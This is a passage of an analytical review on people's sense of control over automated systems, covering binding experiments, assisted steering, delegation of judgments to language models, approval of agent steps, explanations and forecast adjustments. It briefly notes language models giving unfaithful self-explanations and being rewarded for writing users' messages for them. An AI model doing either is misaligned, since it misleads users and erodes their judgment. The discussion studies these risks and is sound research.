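Researchers can ask people how much control they felt, but people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they felt the same in all of them. Many researchers therefore also measure intentional binding, the perceived shortening of the interval between a voluntary act and its effect.

*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes the original procedure. A person watches a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds, presses a key when she likes, and reports where the hand was when she pressed it. In other rounds she hears a tone and reports where the hand was when it sounded. In the remaining rounds her key press causes the tone 250 milliseconds later, and she reports the time of either the press or the tone. People tend to report the press too late and the tone too early,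 so the reported times are closer together than the actual ones.

The table gives the average errors that 20 young adults in *Intentional binding effect in children* made when judging the times of their own actions and of tones.

| Event | Error when it occurred alone | Error when the action caused the tone | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary action | 14.25 ms late | 90 ms late | 75.75 ms later |
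| Tone | 40.75 ms late | 34.75 ms early | 75.5 ms earlier |

The true interval was 250 milliseconds, so the perceived interval was

$$250 - 75.75 - 75.5 = 98.75 \text{ ms}$$

When the movement was involuntary, the same calculation gave 208.5 milliseconds. But individual results varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 109 milliseconds for the voluntary action, so the measure is much better for comparing groups or conditions than for estimating how much agency one person feels.

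Researchers disagree about whether binding measures agency. In *Intentional binding without intentional action* (Suzuki, Lush and colleagues, 2019), people in virtual reality pressed a button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw the button move by itself. Binding was as strong when people watched the hand as when they pressed the button, although in a follow-up experiment people reported more agency over their own presses. Suzuki and colleagues concluded that people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time, whether or not they intended the action.

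Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, could not reproduce this result. Their 26 participants estimated intervals that averaged 467 milliseconds. The average estimate was 271 milliseconds when participants pressed the button themselves, 308 when it moved by itself and 335 when a virtual hand pressed it. Wiesing and Zimmermann suspected that Suzuki's participants had drifted towards middling estimates because short and long intervals came in random order, so in their own experiment they had grouped equal intervals together. They expected the difference between own and watched presses to shrink when they switched to random order. It did not, so their explanation for the disagreement seems to be wrong, or at least incomplete.

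Even if Wiesing and Zimmermann's result is correct, it does not show that intention causes binding. People moved their hands only when they pressed the button themselves, and movement can alter the perception of time. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, controlled for movement by having people press a button in both conditions. In one, the press changed the colour of a picture. In the other, the picture was already changing colour at random, so the change after the press seemed as if it would have happened anyway. People felt responsible for the change only in the first condition, but binding was no stronger there.

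This is the most direct evidence against using binding as a measure of agency, because the feeling changed and the binding did not. Studies that compare binding with people's own reports also give mixed results. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, a 2026 experiment in virtual reality, people with stronger binding reported more agency when the effect followed after 200 milliseconds, but not after 400 or 600. A binding result is therefore more convincing when the reports agree with it.

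### Flying with more and more automation

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, collected both measures in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert pilots, watched an aircraft follow its route. When another aircraft got in the way, the software always detected it. Someone then had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. The experiment had four levels of automation, which divided these steps differently between the participant and the software.

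| Level | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Machine | Person | Person |
| 3 | Machine | Machine | Person |
| 4 | Machine | Machine | Machine |

A message then showed whether the conflict was resolved, after a delay of 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds. Participants estimated the delay after each trial, and after each block of nine trials they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre. Each step up in automation lengthened their estimates and lowered their ratings. The within-person correlation between the two measures averaged −0.84, but each person's correlation was calculated from only four points.

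At level 4, people pressed nothing and judged the delay from a green light, so the comparison with that level has the weakness that Gutzeit and colleagues identified. The differences among levels 1 to 3 are more informative because all three ended with the same button press. They suggest that people feel less agency over an action they did not choose, even if they carry out the last step themselves. However, the effect on time estimates did not appear at the shortest delay.

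People had less to do at each successive level of automation, and their ratings of control accurately reflected this. Berberian and colleagues point out that ratings do not always follow actual control when it is unclear who is acting, but in this task it was clear.

### When help makes people feel more in control

In an experiment by Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 17 students used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square, and the dot responded 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds after each key press. On half of the trials, whenever the dot was heading roughly the right way, the computer ignored key presses that would have turned it away from the square. It ignored 31.5 per cent of presses at the shortest delay and 50.4 per cent at the longest.

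At the two longer delays, the students reached the square faster with this help and also rated their control higher. Only one noticed that many of the commands had no effect on the dot. The researchers had told them that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control, but not that the computer would help.

A person can feel in control of an action that a computer has corrected because the correction can preserve what they intended. The student wants to move the dot to the square but sometimes presses the wrong key. When the computer removes only the wrong presses, the dot does what she intended, though not everything she commanded. The delay between presses and turns makes it hard to match each press with a turn, so she doesn't notice that some turns are missing.

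Cue integration can express this as a balance between two kinds of evidence. Ignored presses lower the evidence from the dot's obedience, while faster arrival raises the evidence from success. If w is the weight on obedience, the change in felt control is

$$\Delta A = -w \times (\text{loss of obedience}) + (1 - w) \times (\text{gain in success})$$

Suppose that the computer's help lowers obedience by 1 point and raises success by 2, and that felt control gives obedience a weight of w and success a weight of 1 − w. With a short delay, obedience is easy to judge, so w might be 0.8, and felt control falls by 0.4 points. With a long delay, w might be 0.2, and felt control rises by 1.4 points. Wen and colleagues explain their results in roughly this way, but the data do not show that the weights changed. At the shortest delay, help did not make people significantly faster, so there was little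 extra success to raise their ratings, whatever its weight.

*Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018) provides better evidence that success affects people's sense of agency. People steered a dot to a target that kept changing unpredictably between white and blue, and the target's colour when the dot arrived decided whether the trial was a success. Their steering was almost the same in successful and failed trials, but they reported more control after successes.

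The students' higher ratings in the first dot experiment were partly justified, though. They had less control over the dot's individual turns, since up to half of their presses did nothing. But without steering, the dot would have kept going straight whether or not the computer helped, so steering improved their chances of arriving quickly by more when the computer filtered out their errors. If ΔP is used to measure control over reaching the square, that control rose. The students would be wrong only to conclude that they had become better at steering. Another group repeated the experiment with people who knew about the help and found the same effect, so knowing about it does not remove the feeling.

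### How much a machine can take over

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, looked for the point at which help starts to reduce people's sense of control. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. They were not told that the computer was reducing their errors by a fixed percentage. If someone's own steering would have put the cursor 100 pixels from the centre, 33 per cent automation put it 67 pixels away, and 90 per cent put it 10 pixels away. With full automation the joystick did not affect the cursor's position, but the cursor disappeared if people stopped moving the joystick for more than a second.

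People felt more in control with 33 per cent automation than with none. From 66 to 90 per cent, their ratings of control did not differ significantly from those for manual control, and at 95 and 100 per cent they were lower. People rated their own performance higher at every level of automation than without it, and highest with full automation.

Ueda and colleagues conclude that people may keep their sense of agency even when they contribute only a little. This resembles the finding that people would accept a forecasting model if they could edit it even slightly, but the explanation may differ, because people who edit a model know exactly what they changed, while the joystick users did not know how much the computer was correcting.

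In one participant's recorded movements, the joystick strayed further from the target as the computer helped more, but the corrected cursor hid this. The visible error was so small that people had little information for correcting their steering. A person at 90 per cent automation can therefore steer considerably worse than someone steering unaided but report about as much control, and would discover this only if the help stopped.

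Driving is also a continuous task, but help does not always increase drivers' sense of control. In a simulator study described in Wen and colleagues' review of driving, the system intervened only when the car left the road, yet drivers reported significantly less agency than when they drove manually. They could probably feel each intervention and knew from it that they had made a mistake. In another study, operators of a remote-controlled construction machine kept almost all of their sense of agency when software blended their path with an ideal one. They felt much less agency when the software helped them reach the goal without following their path.

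These results fit the flight experiment better than they first seem to. Help appears to preserve or raise people's sense of agency when it improves how well they do something they are already trying to do, and to lower it when the help takes over the choice or is obvious. This interpretation draws on different tasks and small samples, and nobody has varied all of these features in one experiment.

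### Help from a language model

A manager who asks a language model for a market analysis types a sentence and receives a page. She could not have predicted its wording, so she can judge only roughly whether the page is her work by comparing it with what she intended. If the results of the dot experiments apply here, she will judge her contribution largely by the quality of the page. She may then feel more in control after a good draft than after a bad one, even if she typed the same sentence for both.

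In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) tested unrequested help. Their 32 participants answered difficult factual questions, such as how a turbocharger works, while sensors recorded their mouse movements and the electrical activity of their skin. Software used these signals to guess when someone was struggling, and a language model then offered an explanation. Liu and colleagues compared this timing with random timing and with timing deliberately set to contradict the signals.

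Well-timed help raised accuracy from 41 to 62 per cent and cut the share of occasions when the system missed a need for help from 50.9 to 22.9 per cent. People rated the well-timed version as more efficient, dependable and benevolent, and they also accepted its help most often. But finding a system dependable is not the same as feeling in control, since people can depend on a helper that decides everything. All three versions offered help without a request, so the comparison shows the effect of timing but not how people would have felt if they had decided when to ask.

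When a system offers help only on request, people have more control over the help, but many never use it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which often fewer than 10 per cent of people used optional explanations, and many had already misunderstood a question by the time help came.

What people say can differ more from what they do over months of use. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studied requests in which people hand a personal judgment to a language model, and defined for each kind of request an alternative that leaves the judgment with the user. Asking whether to quit a job treats the model as a decision-maker, while asking for ways to think it through treats it as a strategist. In writing, the model can be a ghostwriter, who writes the message to a friend, or an editor, who improves one the user has written.

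In one study, researchers collected 140,000 prompts from 52 people who donated their chat histories, then showed each person an analysis. Participants had underestimated how often they handed over judgments. Many were surprised and dissatisfied, and said they intended to do it less.

The logs show what people asked for, but not whether they followed the answers. Someone who asks whether to quit her job may ignore the advice, or may learn from her disappointment at the answer that she had already decided. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that people's reactions to a coin flip can reveal their preferences in the same way. The 52 people who volunteered their chat histories also may not be typical. But the finding matters for the sense of agency because each request feels like the user's own act. A user chooses to ask, writes the question and gets an answer, but she can't tell from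 that experience how much of the judgment she has given away.

A model's behaviour also affects how many judgments people hand over to it. In data from 1,015 people, Cheng and colleagues found that models biased towards a particular point of view led people to hand over more. They also cite an analysis of conversations in which models wrote sensitive personal messages for users word for word. Users could rate these conversations more highly than others, so approval ratings may reward a model for reducing users' part in their own writing.

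### When approval becomes routine

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, and its user may have to approve each one. A planning agent might read the sales data, change the forecast, place an order and email the supplier. A manager who approves each step is in much the same position as people at level 3 of the flight experiment, where the machine chose and set the heading and the person pressed the button. People at that level felt less agency than those who chose the heading themselves, but more than those who only watched.

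By the ΔP measure, a user who must approve each step a system proposes has complete control over those steps, because each one happens if she approves it and doesn't happen if she refuses. This is true even if she approves everything without reading it, although her judgment then no longer affects the result. Detecting that loss requires checking whether she treats good and bad proposals differently.

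Suppose the agent proposes 200 steps, four of which are harmful. The table shows three managers who all have the same power to refuse.

| Manager | Harmful steps refused | Harmless steps refused | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads every proposal | 75% | 2% | 73 points |
| Refuses one in twenty at random | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Nothing happened without the third manager's permission. But if she concludes that the outcome reflects her judgment, she has an illusion of control, and pressing the button 200 times may encourage it.

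She can easily become the third manager without deciding to. Reading each proposal for 20 seconds takes 67 minutes, while approving each one in two seconds takes less than seven. Experience may also seem to justify the shortcut. If 2 per cent of steps are harmful, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of the first 50 is, and if she has stopped reading closely, she won't notice the harmful ones that do appear.

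Research on driving suggests that requiring a visible sign of attention does not solve this problem. Wen, Kuroki and Asama describe a study in which reminders from a partly automated car got people to hold the wheel and look at the road, but the people were not ready to act and still failed to stop the car from hitting an object. A manager may likewise click an approval button without being ready to intervene.

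When an agent plans an order for a user, asking her to choose between three plans might work better than asking her to approve one, since people feel more agency when they have more options. Having to compare the plans would also give her a reason to read them. But the agent would still choose the three plans, so she could feel much more in control of the order while having only a little more influence over it.

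## Whether insight into the system can stand in for control

An AI agent that orders stock could decide on its own and show the manager each planned order and the reasons for it. She would have insight into the system but no power to change the order. This would suit many designers, because checking every order takes time and a manager's edits can make a good forecast worse. But it would work only if insight satisfied her wish for control, and even then she might get none of the practical benefits of control.

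### What insight gives a user

If the agent tells the manager that it will order 400 units tomorrow because a promotion should raise sales, she knows what the system will do next and feels that she understands the order. She may also notice that the order is wrong, for instance because she has heard that the promotion is off.

Knowing about the order in advance gives her no control over it, though she may use the knowledge to control something else, such as how much space is free in the warehouse. Feeling that she understands the order does not change it either. Noticing the mistake gives her actual control only if she is allowed to stop or change the order; otherwise she learns a day early that she will have too much stock.

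The power to act can be just as useless without insight. Schaffer (2016), in *A Quantitative Investigation into the Design Trade-offs in Decision Support Systems*, gives the example of the Air France 447 crash, in which ice made the speed sensor readings invalid. The pilots could fly the plane themselves but did not understand the system well enough to compensate as the plane slowed.

How much a manager gains from being able to override a system depends on how well she can tell its good orders from its bad ones. Let e be the share of orders that the system gets wrong, h the share of wrong orders that she rejects, f the share of good orders that she rejects by mistake, and q the chance that her own replacement is right. Overriding then changes the share of right orders by

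$$\text{gain} = e\,h\,q - (1-e)\,f\,(1-q)$$

The first part is the wrong orders she corrects, and the second is the good orders she makes worse. The table assumes that her own orders are right 70 per cent of the time and compares three explanations that affect her differently.

| Effect of the explanation | Wrong orders she rejects | Good orders she rejects | Gain if the system errs in 20% of orders | Gain if it errs in 2% |
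| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helps her see errors | 60% | 10% | +6.0 points | −2.1 points |
| Reassures her about every order | 20% | 5% | +1.6 points | −1.2 points |
| Makes her suspicious of every order | 70% | 40% | +0.2 points | −10.8 points |

If she can't override the system, the gain is zero in every row, however good the explanation is. The last column shows that an explanation that helps with a mediocre system can do harm with an excellent one, because most of the orders she could reject are good. She would need to reject far fewer orders to benefit from overriding the better system.

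### Why knowing what comes next might feel like control

The argument that insight can substitute for control concerns the user's sense of control, which can rise even when her actual control does not. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* proposes that explaining a system's decisions increases the user's sense of agency, which makes the system more acceptable to her. The comparator model gives one reason to expect the increase in agency. Someone watching a machine act has no prediction of her own to compare with what happens, and a message about the machine's next move gives her one.

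Some of the evidence comes from very simple experiments, described in the review, in which people pressed keys after a cue shown too briefly to notice. They reported more control when the cue matched the response they then made, apparently because the match made choosing easier. In a later version, people also reported more control over effects they expected, and the cue made a difference only when the effect was unexpected. Both predicting an effect and finding an action easy to choose can therefore raise the sense of control.

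Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018), in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, applied this idea to people supervising an automated aircraft task. In two experiments, messages announcing what the system was about to do improved both acceptance of the system and performance. According to the review, the supervisors' sense of control also rose. But the experiments varied only what people knew, not how much they could do, so they couldn't test whether the messages made up for lost control.

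A later experiment in the same line of research, *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions*, varied both what people knew about a system's decision and whether the system made that decision for them. When people had more information, they had a stronger sense of agency, were more confident and performed better. They also reported putting less control into the task. They may have saved unnecessary effort, or they may have become less watchful, and it is not possible to tell which from their reports.

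The most telling result is still the mirror experiment, in which people felt some control over a helper's hands just from hearing the movements announced in advance. They had no actual control, so foresight can produce a sense of control by itself.

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* acknowledges that the control people feel over an automated system may be illusory, and that deliberately inducing this feeling raises ethical questions. It defends the idea on the grounds that the feeling may keep operators engaged. People who only supervise a system have trouble detecting its errors and taking over when it fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. The hope is reasonable, but the argument then depends on whether feeling in control helps operators detect errors. If it does not, or if operators are not allowed to intervene when they detect a failure, the illusion's only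 benefit is their approval.

The evidence is also less independent than the number of papers suggests. Bruno Berberian, who led the flight experiment on levels of automation, is also an author of the review, of the experiments by Le Goff and colleagues, and of an experiment that varied insight, freedom of choice and the system's reliability separately.

### Showing a system's confidence to people who can and cannot choose

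*The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) reports an experiment in which people pressed an arrow key to avoid a cloud of dots moving left or right among other dots that moved at random. People chose the direction on half of the 432 trials, and on the other half they had to follow the computer's choice. On half of the trials, people also saw how confident the computer was in each direction. There were three versions of the computer, which did worse than people, about as well, and better.

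Vantrepotte and colleagues used intentional binding to measure the sense of agency. A sound followed each key press, and the table shows by how many milliseconds people underestimated the interval between the two. The figures in the second row were calculated from the reported averages.

| | Person chooses | Computer chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence hidden | 121 | 156 |
| Confidence shown | about 153 | about 147 |

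Showing people the computer's confidence increased binding when they chose for themselves, but when the computer chose, binding fell slightly, from 156 to 147. Insight therefore seems to have added to people's sense of agency when they already had control, without replacing control when they had none.

This reading assumes that binding tracks the sense of agency, but the first row gives a reason to doubt that. When the display was hidden, binding was stronger on trials where the computer chose than on trials where people did, when it should have been weaker. Vantrepotte and colleagues chose not to ask people how much control they felt, because they worried that the answers would influence how acceptable people then found the system. The experiment therefore cannot settle whether people felt in control.

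Vantrepotte and colleagues summarise the result as an increase in the sense of agency with the more explicable system, but they report no significant overall effect. Averaged over all trials, binding was only about 12 milliseconds stronger with the display. The display clearly changed the influence of the computer's reliability. When people could see the computer's confidence, they underestimated the interval by 184 milliseconds with the least reliable version and by 121 with the most reliable. When they could not, reliability made no significant difference. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that the display showed people when they needed to put more effort into the task themselves.

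On that account, a good explanation should make a user feel less agency over a system that works well, because she can see that it works without her. This is hard to reconcile with the review's proposal that people accept a system because explanations raise their sense of agency. In this experiment, the most reliable computer was the most acceptable to people but produced the weakest binding. Vantrepotte and colleagues reply that binding and acceptability measure different things. That may be true, but the experiment still doesn't support the proposal that explanations increase acceptance by raising the sense of agency.

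### Explanations beside the power to influence a system

In two experiments for a dissertation, Schaffer varied explanation, control and the algorithm's error. One experiment used a recommender system and the other the Diner's Dilemma, a game in which people who share a restaurant bill each decide what to order. "Explanation" meant how much of the display showed the system's workings. "Control" meant how much input the system took from the user besides the data, so it was closer to process control than to the right to overrule a result.

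Schaffer reports the main finding for explanation and control together. Explanations from complex algorithms and control over them raised trust, satisfaction, interaction with the system and willingness to follow its advice, but also led people to form incorrect beliefs about the data. If explanation and control affect users' attitudes in the same way, a designer could use one in place of the other to please users, but either would also lead them to form incorrect beliefs.

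An explanation could mislead people about data if they take its description of a model as a description of the world. If software attributes its forecast of 400 units to a promotion, the manager may conclude that promotions sell 400 units, when the forecast is based only on last year's promotion, which coincided with good weather. Control could mislead her similarly. If she sets a recommender to favour well-reviewed suppliers, she may take the resulting list as evidence that well-reviewed suppliers are the best ones.

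Schaffer also found that explanations affected people's willingness to follow advice partly by changing how accurately they understood the system.

The bicycle experiment by Bohlen and colleagues comes closest to comparing an explanation with a right to edit. They think the right to edit may do more to reduce algorithm aversion, which counts against the idea that insight can stand in for control, at least when people are deciding whether to use a model at all.

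### What an explanation contains

Explanations vary in how informative they are, and a persuasive one may do very little to help people find mistakes. A common method is SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs. For example, a model might estimate the chance that a used car is worth more than $15,000. Without any information about the car, it gives a 40 per cent chance. Low mileage alone raises this to 50 per cent, a premium brand alone raises it to 55, and both together raise it to 85.

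The credit for low mileage depends on which feature comes first. It adds 10 points if it comes before the brand and 30 if it comes after, so its share is the average, 20 points. The brand's share is the average of 15 and 35, or 25 points. The shares add up neatly:

$$40 + 20 + 25 = 85$$

These bars show a buyer which features moved the estimate, but not that the two features have a much larger effect together than separately, or whether 85 per cent is a sensible figure. If the seller has typed 20,000 miles instead of 200,000, the bars will correctly show that low mileage raised the estimate. The buyer will spot the mistake only if she knows something about the car that the model was not given.

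Language models widen the gap between satisfying and informative explanations because they can explain themselves in fluent prose. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) calls an explanation plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, useful if it helps them achieve a goal such as making a better decision, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Sun warns that an unfaithful explanation can give users unjustified confidence or hide how a model fails.

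Sun's work covers three forms of explanation: highlighted input words, explanations in ordinary sentences, and step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Highlights are easy to check, because a researcher can delete a highlighted word and see whether the output changes, but they don't show connections between words. In one of Sun's examples, a model checks a claim against evidence, and highlighting the name "Rodney" would not show that the model had matched the name in the claim with the same name in the evidence. Sentences can describe such a connection, but a model can also write a convincing sentence about a connection it never used.

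Sun's thesis also includes a user study on fact-checking that looks at evidence alongside explanations. A faithful explanation lets readers see why the model reached its verdict, while the evidence lets them judge whether the verdict is true. A manager who wants to catch a bad forecast may therefore be better off with last year's sales figures than with an explanation of how the model weighed them.

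### Satisfaction

People like systems that show something of what they are doing. In the experiment by Vantrepotte and colleagues, average satisfaction was 59.6 with the confidence display and 55.3 without it, and average usefulness was 58.8 with it and 54.0 without, although the computer performed equally well in both cases. Reliability had a far larger effect on usefulness ratings, which rose from 45.1 for the least reliable version to 67.0 for the most reliable, more than four times the difference the display made.

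The display significantly raised satisfaction only with the least reliable version. People may have appreciated a warning that the computer was unsure, which would be a good reason to like the display. They may also have forgiven a poor system because it seemed open about its limits. In either case, a company that added such a display to a bad tool would see happier users.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tried a wider range of aids. Their 108 participants answered 20 questions about planning meals for people with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then with an AI system's suggestion, and then with the suggestion and one of six aids. The aids included a text explanation, a visual explanation, the AI's confidence, and a way for people to enter their own feedback.

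Chen and colleagues found that people were more satisfied after using the visual explanations (5.8 against 5.3 before) and rated the system as more reliable (6.0 against 5.3), but found no sign that they engaged more with the decisions. Text explanations also raised reliability ratings. Trust did not rise with either kind of explanation, and if anything fell slightly. Satisfaction rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points with text explanations, visual explanations and confidence alike, and with 18 people per aid these differences are too small to rank the aids. Some of the rise could come from getting used to the system, because the ratings compare people before and after they had used it for 20 questions.

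### Reliance

Chen and colleagues' data also show that people needed help telling good suggestions from bad ones. People who had been right before seeing any aid switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases where the AI was wrong (46 per cent), while people who had been wrong switched to the right answer in 200 of 481 cases where the AI was right (42 per cent). The suggestions raised people's accuracy only from 65 to 68 per cent, although the AI was right 78 per cent of the time.

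An explanation should ideally make the first of these percentages fall and the second rise. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unveiling the hidden layer* by asking 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants saw an AI system's verdict on each car, and 102 of them also saw SHAP explanations. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time, no better than chance. Participants got no feedback on their own accuracy or the AI's.

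Matschak and colleagues counted how often people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one (a wrong switch) and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one (a right switch). Afterwards, people rated how well they understood the AI's reasoning, how competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

People who felt they understood the AI also tended to think it competent and to hold it responsible, and both beliefs went with more wrong switches. Among people with equal trust who assigned equal responsibility, however, those who felt they understood it made fewer wrong switches. Matschak and colleagues put these associations on a common scale and added them up:

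$$\underbrace{0.211}_{\text{through trust}} + \underbrace{0.217}_{\text{through responsibility}} - \underbrace{0.255}_{\text{direct}} = 0.173$$

On balance, people who felt they understood the AI made more wrong switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency raises reliance more readily than it gets people to correct their beliefs.

The study supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. Feeling informed had almost the same overall association with right switches (0.174) as with wrong switches (0.173). Trust and responsibility accounted for the association with wrong switches, but not significantly for the association with right ones. There were also fewer right switches to analyse, at 0.6 per person against 1.0 wrong switches.

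A person can make a right switch only if her first answer was wrong, so the lower number of right switches does not mean that people resisted good advice. Suppose that people's first answers were right 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the AI was right. In 12 tasks, they would have had 4.2 opportunities for a wrong switch and 1.8 for a right one. They would have taken bad advice on 24 per cent of those opportunities and good advice on 33 per cent.

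The larger problem is that only the explanations were randomly assigned. People rated transparency, trust and responsibility after the task, and someone who had followed the AI several times might well call it clear and competent to justify this. A simpler comparison, based on the reported correlations, is between people with and without explanations. Those with explanations made about 0.3 more wrong switches in 12 tasks and less than 0.1 more right switches. Either difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives no sign that explanations helped people use the advice well, and only weak evidence that they did harm.

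People who felt they understood the AI attributed more responsibility for the outcome to it, which suggests that understanding a system does not make its results feel like one's own. Seeing the reasons may make a system seem more like a colleague who has thought the matter through. The explanations themselves had only a slight association with responsibility, so the finding rests mainly on comparing people who differed in how well they felt they understood the AI.

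People may also feel they understand a system when they don't. Matschak and colleagues asked people whether they could understand why and how the AI made its recommendations, but did not test whether they actually could. A researcher could test this by asking people to predict the AI's verdict on a new car. If those who felt well informed predicted no better than the rest, the explanations would have satisfied them without teaching them anything about the system.

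### Error detection

People made better use of insight when it told them how far to trust a particular output. When participants in the experiment by Vantrepotte and colleagues could choose, they avoided the cloud on 82.2 per cent of trials with the confidence display and 78.8 per cent without it. The display helped them do this significantly more often only with the most reliable computer, but it raised their satisfaction significantly only with the least reliable one.

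The display also helped people judge the computer more accurately when they had to follow it. They rated how much they agreed with each choice it made for them. On difficult trials, their ratings distinguished all three versions of the computer when they could see its confidence, but only the best from the worst when they could not. They could use this better judgment to improve their results only on trials where they had a free choice.

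Confidence levels also did best in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, where they significantly improved accuracy. The paper is inconsistent about the other explanations, with an improvement from text explanations in the abstract but from visual ones in the detailed results. Entering feedback made people engage more with the questions but did not significantly improve their answers. That comparison is weak evidence about control, since people had the final say over their answers with every aid. With only 18 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed the effect of a useful aid.

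A confidence figure plausibly helps more than a list of reasons. A user who sees that the system's confidence is only 55 per cent knows at once that she should look harder, whereas she has to work out what a list of reasons implies about the chance of error. But this depends on the figure being accurate, since a system that reported 95 per cent confidence in its mistakes would mislead users. Vantrepotte and colleagues matched the computer's stated confidence to its reliability and the difficulty of the trial.

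Matschak and colleagues recommend safeguards including warnings that an explanation may be imprecise, a reminder that the final decision is the user's, and a requirement to record one's own judgment before seeing the explanation. They did not test these safeguards. Their participants already gave a first judgment, which the researchers needed to count switches, and still made about one wrong switch each. A reminder about responsibility might make a user more careful, but she still would not know which recommendation to doubt.

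One recommendation for AI agents that act in many steps is to keep users informed about intermediate actions and accumulating uncertainty, and to let them intervene before the system does anything consequential. For example, a manager whose agent orders stock would see the agent's uncertainty about a promotion in time to stop the order.

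## What the sense of control does to the quality of decisions

A manager who stops her agent's order may prevent a mistake or block a good decision. When she changes a numerical output, such as a sales forecast, the effect depends on how often her changes go in the right direction and how large they are.

### When an edit helps

Suppose that an algorithm forecasts sales of a, the manager adds d to the forecast, and actual sales turn out to be y. Forecasters often judge accuracy by the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecasts and results. Her edit changes the squared error of one forecast by

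$$(a + d - y)^2 - (a - y)^2 = d^2 - 2d\,(y - a)$$

Her edits therefore reduce the mean squared error only if

$$\text{average of } d\,(y-a) \;>\; \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{average of } d^2$$

y − a is the correction the forecast needed. The left side is large when she raises forecasts that were too low and cuts those that were too high. The right side is the penalty for editing, which quadruples when the edits double in size.

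Suppose the algorithm is always off by 10 units, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and a user always shifts its forecast by 5. If she shifts it the right way, the error falls to 5 and the squared error falls from 100 to 25. If she shifts it the wrong way, the error rises to 15 and the squared error to 225. Since a wrong edit adds 125 and a right one removes only 75, more than 62.5 per cent of her edits, or 125 / (125 + 75), must go the right way to lower the average squared error. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of edit.

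| Size of every edit | Share that must go the right way | Mean squared error if all go the right way | Mean squared error if all go the wrong way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edits | – | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | more than 55% | 64 | 144 |
| 5 | more than 62.5% | 25 | 225 |
| 10 | more than 75% | 0 | 400 |
| 20 | no share is enough | 100 | 900 |

Limiting the size of edits therefore limits the harm they can do. With a limit of 2 units, the user can raise the mean squared error from 100 to at most 144, though she also can't get it below 64. If 60 per cent of her edits go the right way, shifting the forecasts by 5 makes them worse (the mean squared error rises to 105), while shifting them by 2 makes them better (it falls to 96).

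If the company instead looks at the average absolute error, which does not square the differences, she only needs more than half of her edits to go in the right direction, provided that none overshoots.

### Adjusting forecasts at work

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies whose staff could adjust the computer's forecasts. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests a general bias towards optimism.

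The table assumes that people judge the direction of an adjustment equally well whatever its size, which may be why it seems to contradict the finding about small adjustments by giving them the lowest required success rate. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* gives a reason to doubt that assumption. A large adjustment takes some courage, so people are likely to make one only when they have a very good reason. A small one needs no such reason and may express little more than a wish to have a say. Each small adjustment does limited harm, but a planner who makes hundreds of them also spends a lot of time on them.

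Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2023), in *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning*, examined six demand-planning datasets and found that adjustments improved the forecast only about half the time. Adjusting could still be worthwhile if the improvements were larger than the losses, but when all adjustments are the same size, a success rate of one half raises the mean squared error, as in the example above. The motives Fildes and Goodwin list include using sales and marketing information that the computer may lack, reacting to a large error in the previous forecast, and optimism. Reacting to the last error is a poor reason to adjust if that error was just bad luck.

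### Overriding stock decisions and prices

Forecast accuracy is only a stand-in for what a company wants. Suppose a shop forecasts demand for a part at 10 units and stocks 10, but demand is equally likely to be 8 or 12. Each missed sale costs 30 and each unsold part costs 5, so stocking 10 costs 35 on average and stocking 12 costs only 10. A manager who raises the forecast to 12 doubles its mean squared error, from 4 to 8, but saves the shop money, although a well-designed stock algorithm would allow for this itself. Because a less accurate forecast can be more profitable, experiments that measure profit are especially useful.

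In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha report on a retailer of car replacement parts that let its merchants override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for growing ones, probably because growing products have short sales histories and merchants can know things about them that the tool can't infer from the data.

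A later experiment at a spare parts chain had the opposite result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele found that profitability rose by 4.92 per cent on average when merchants could adjust the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. Only 521 of the 17,476 products were in their growth stage, so those products probably don't account for the whole gain.

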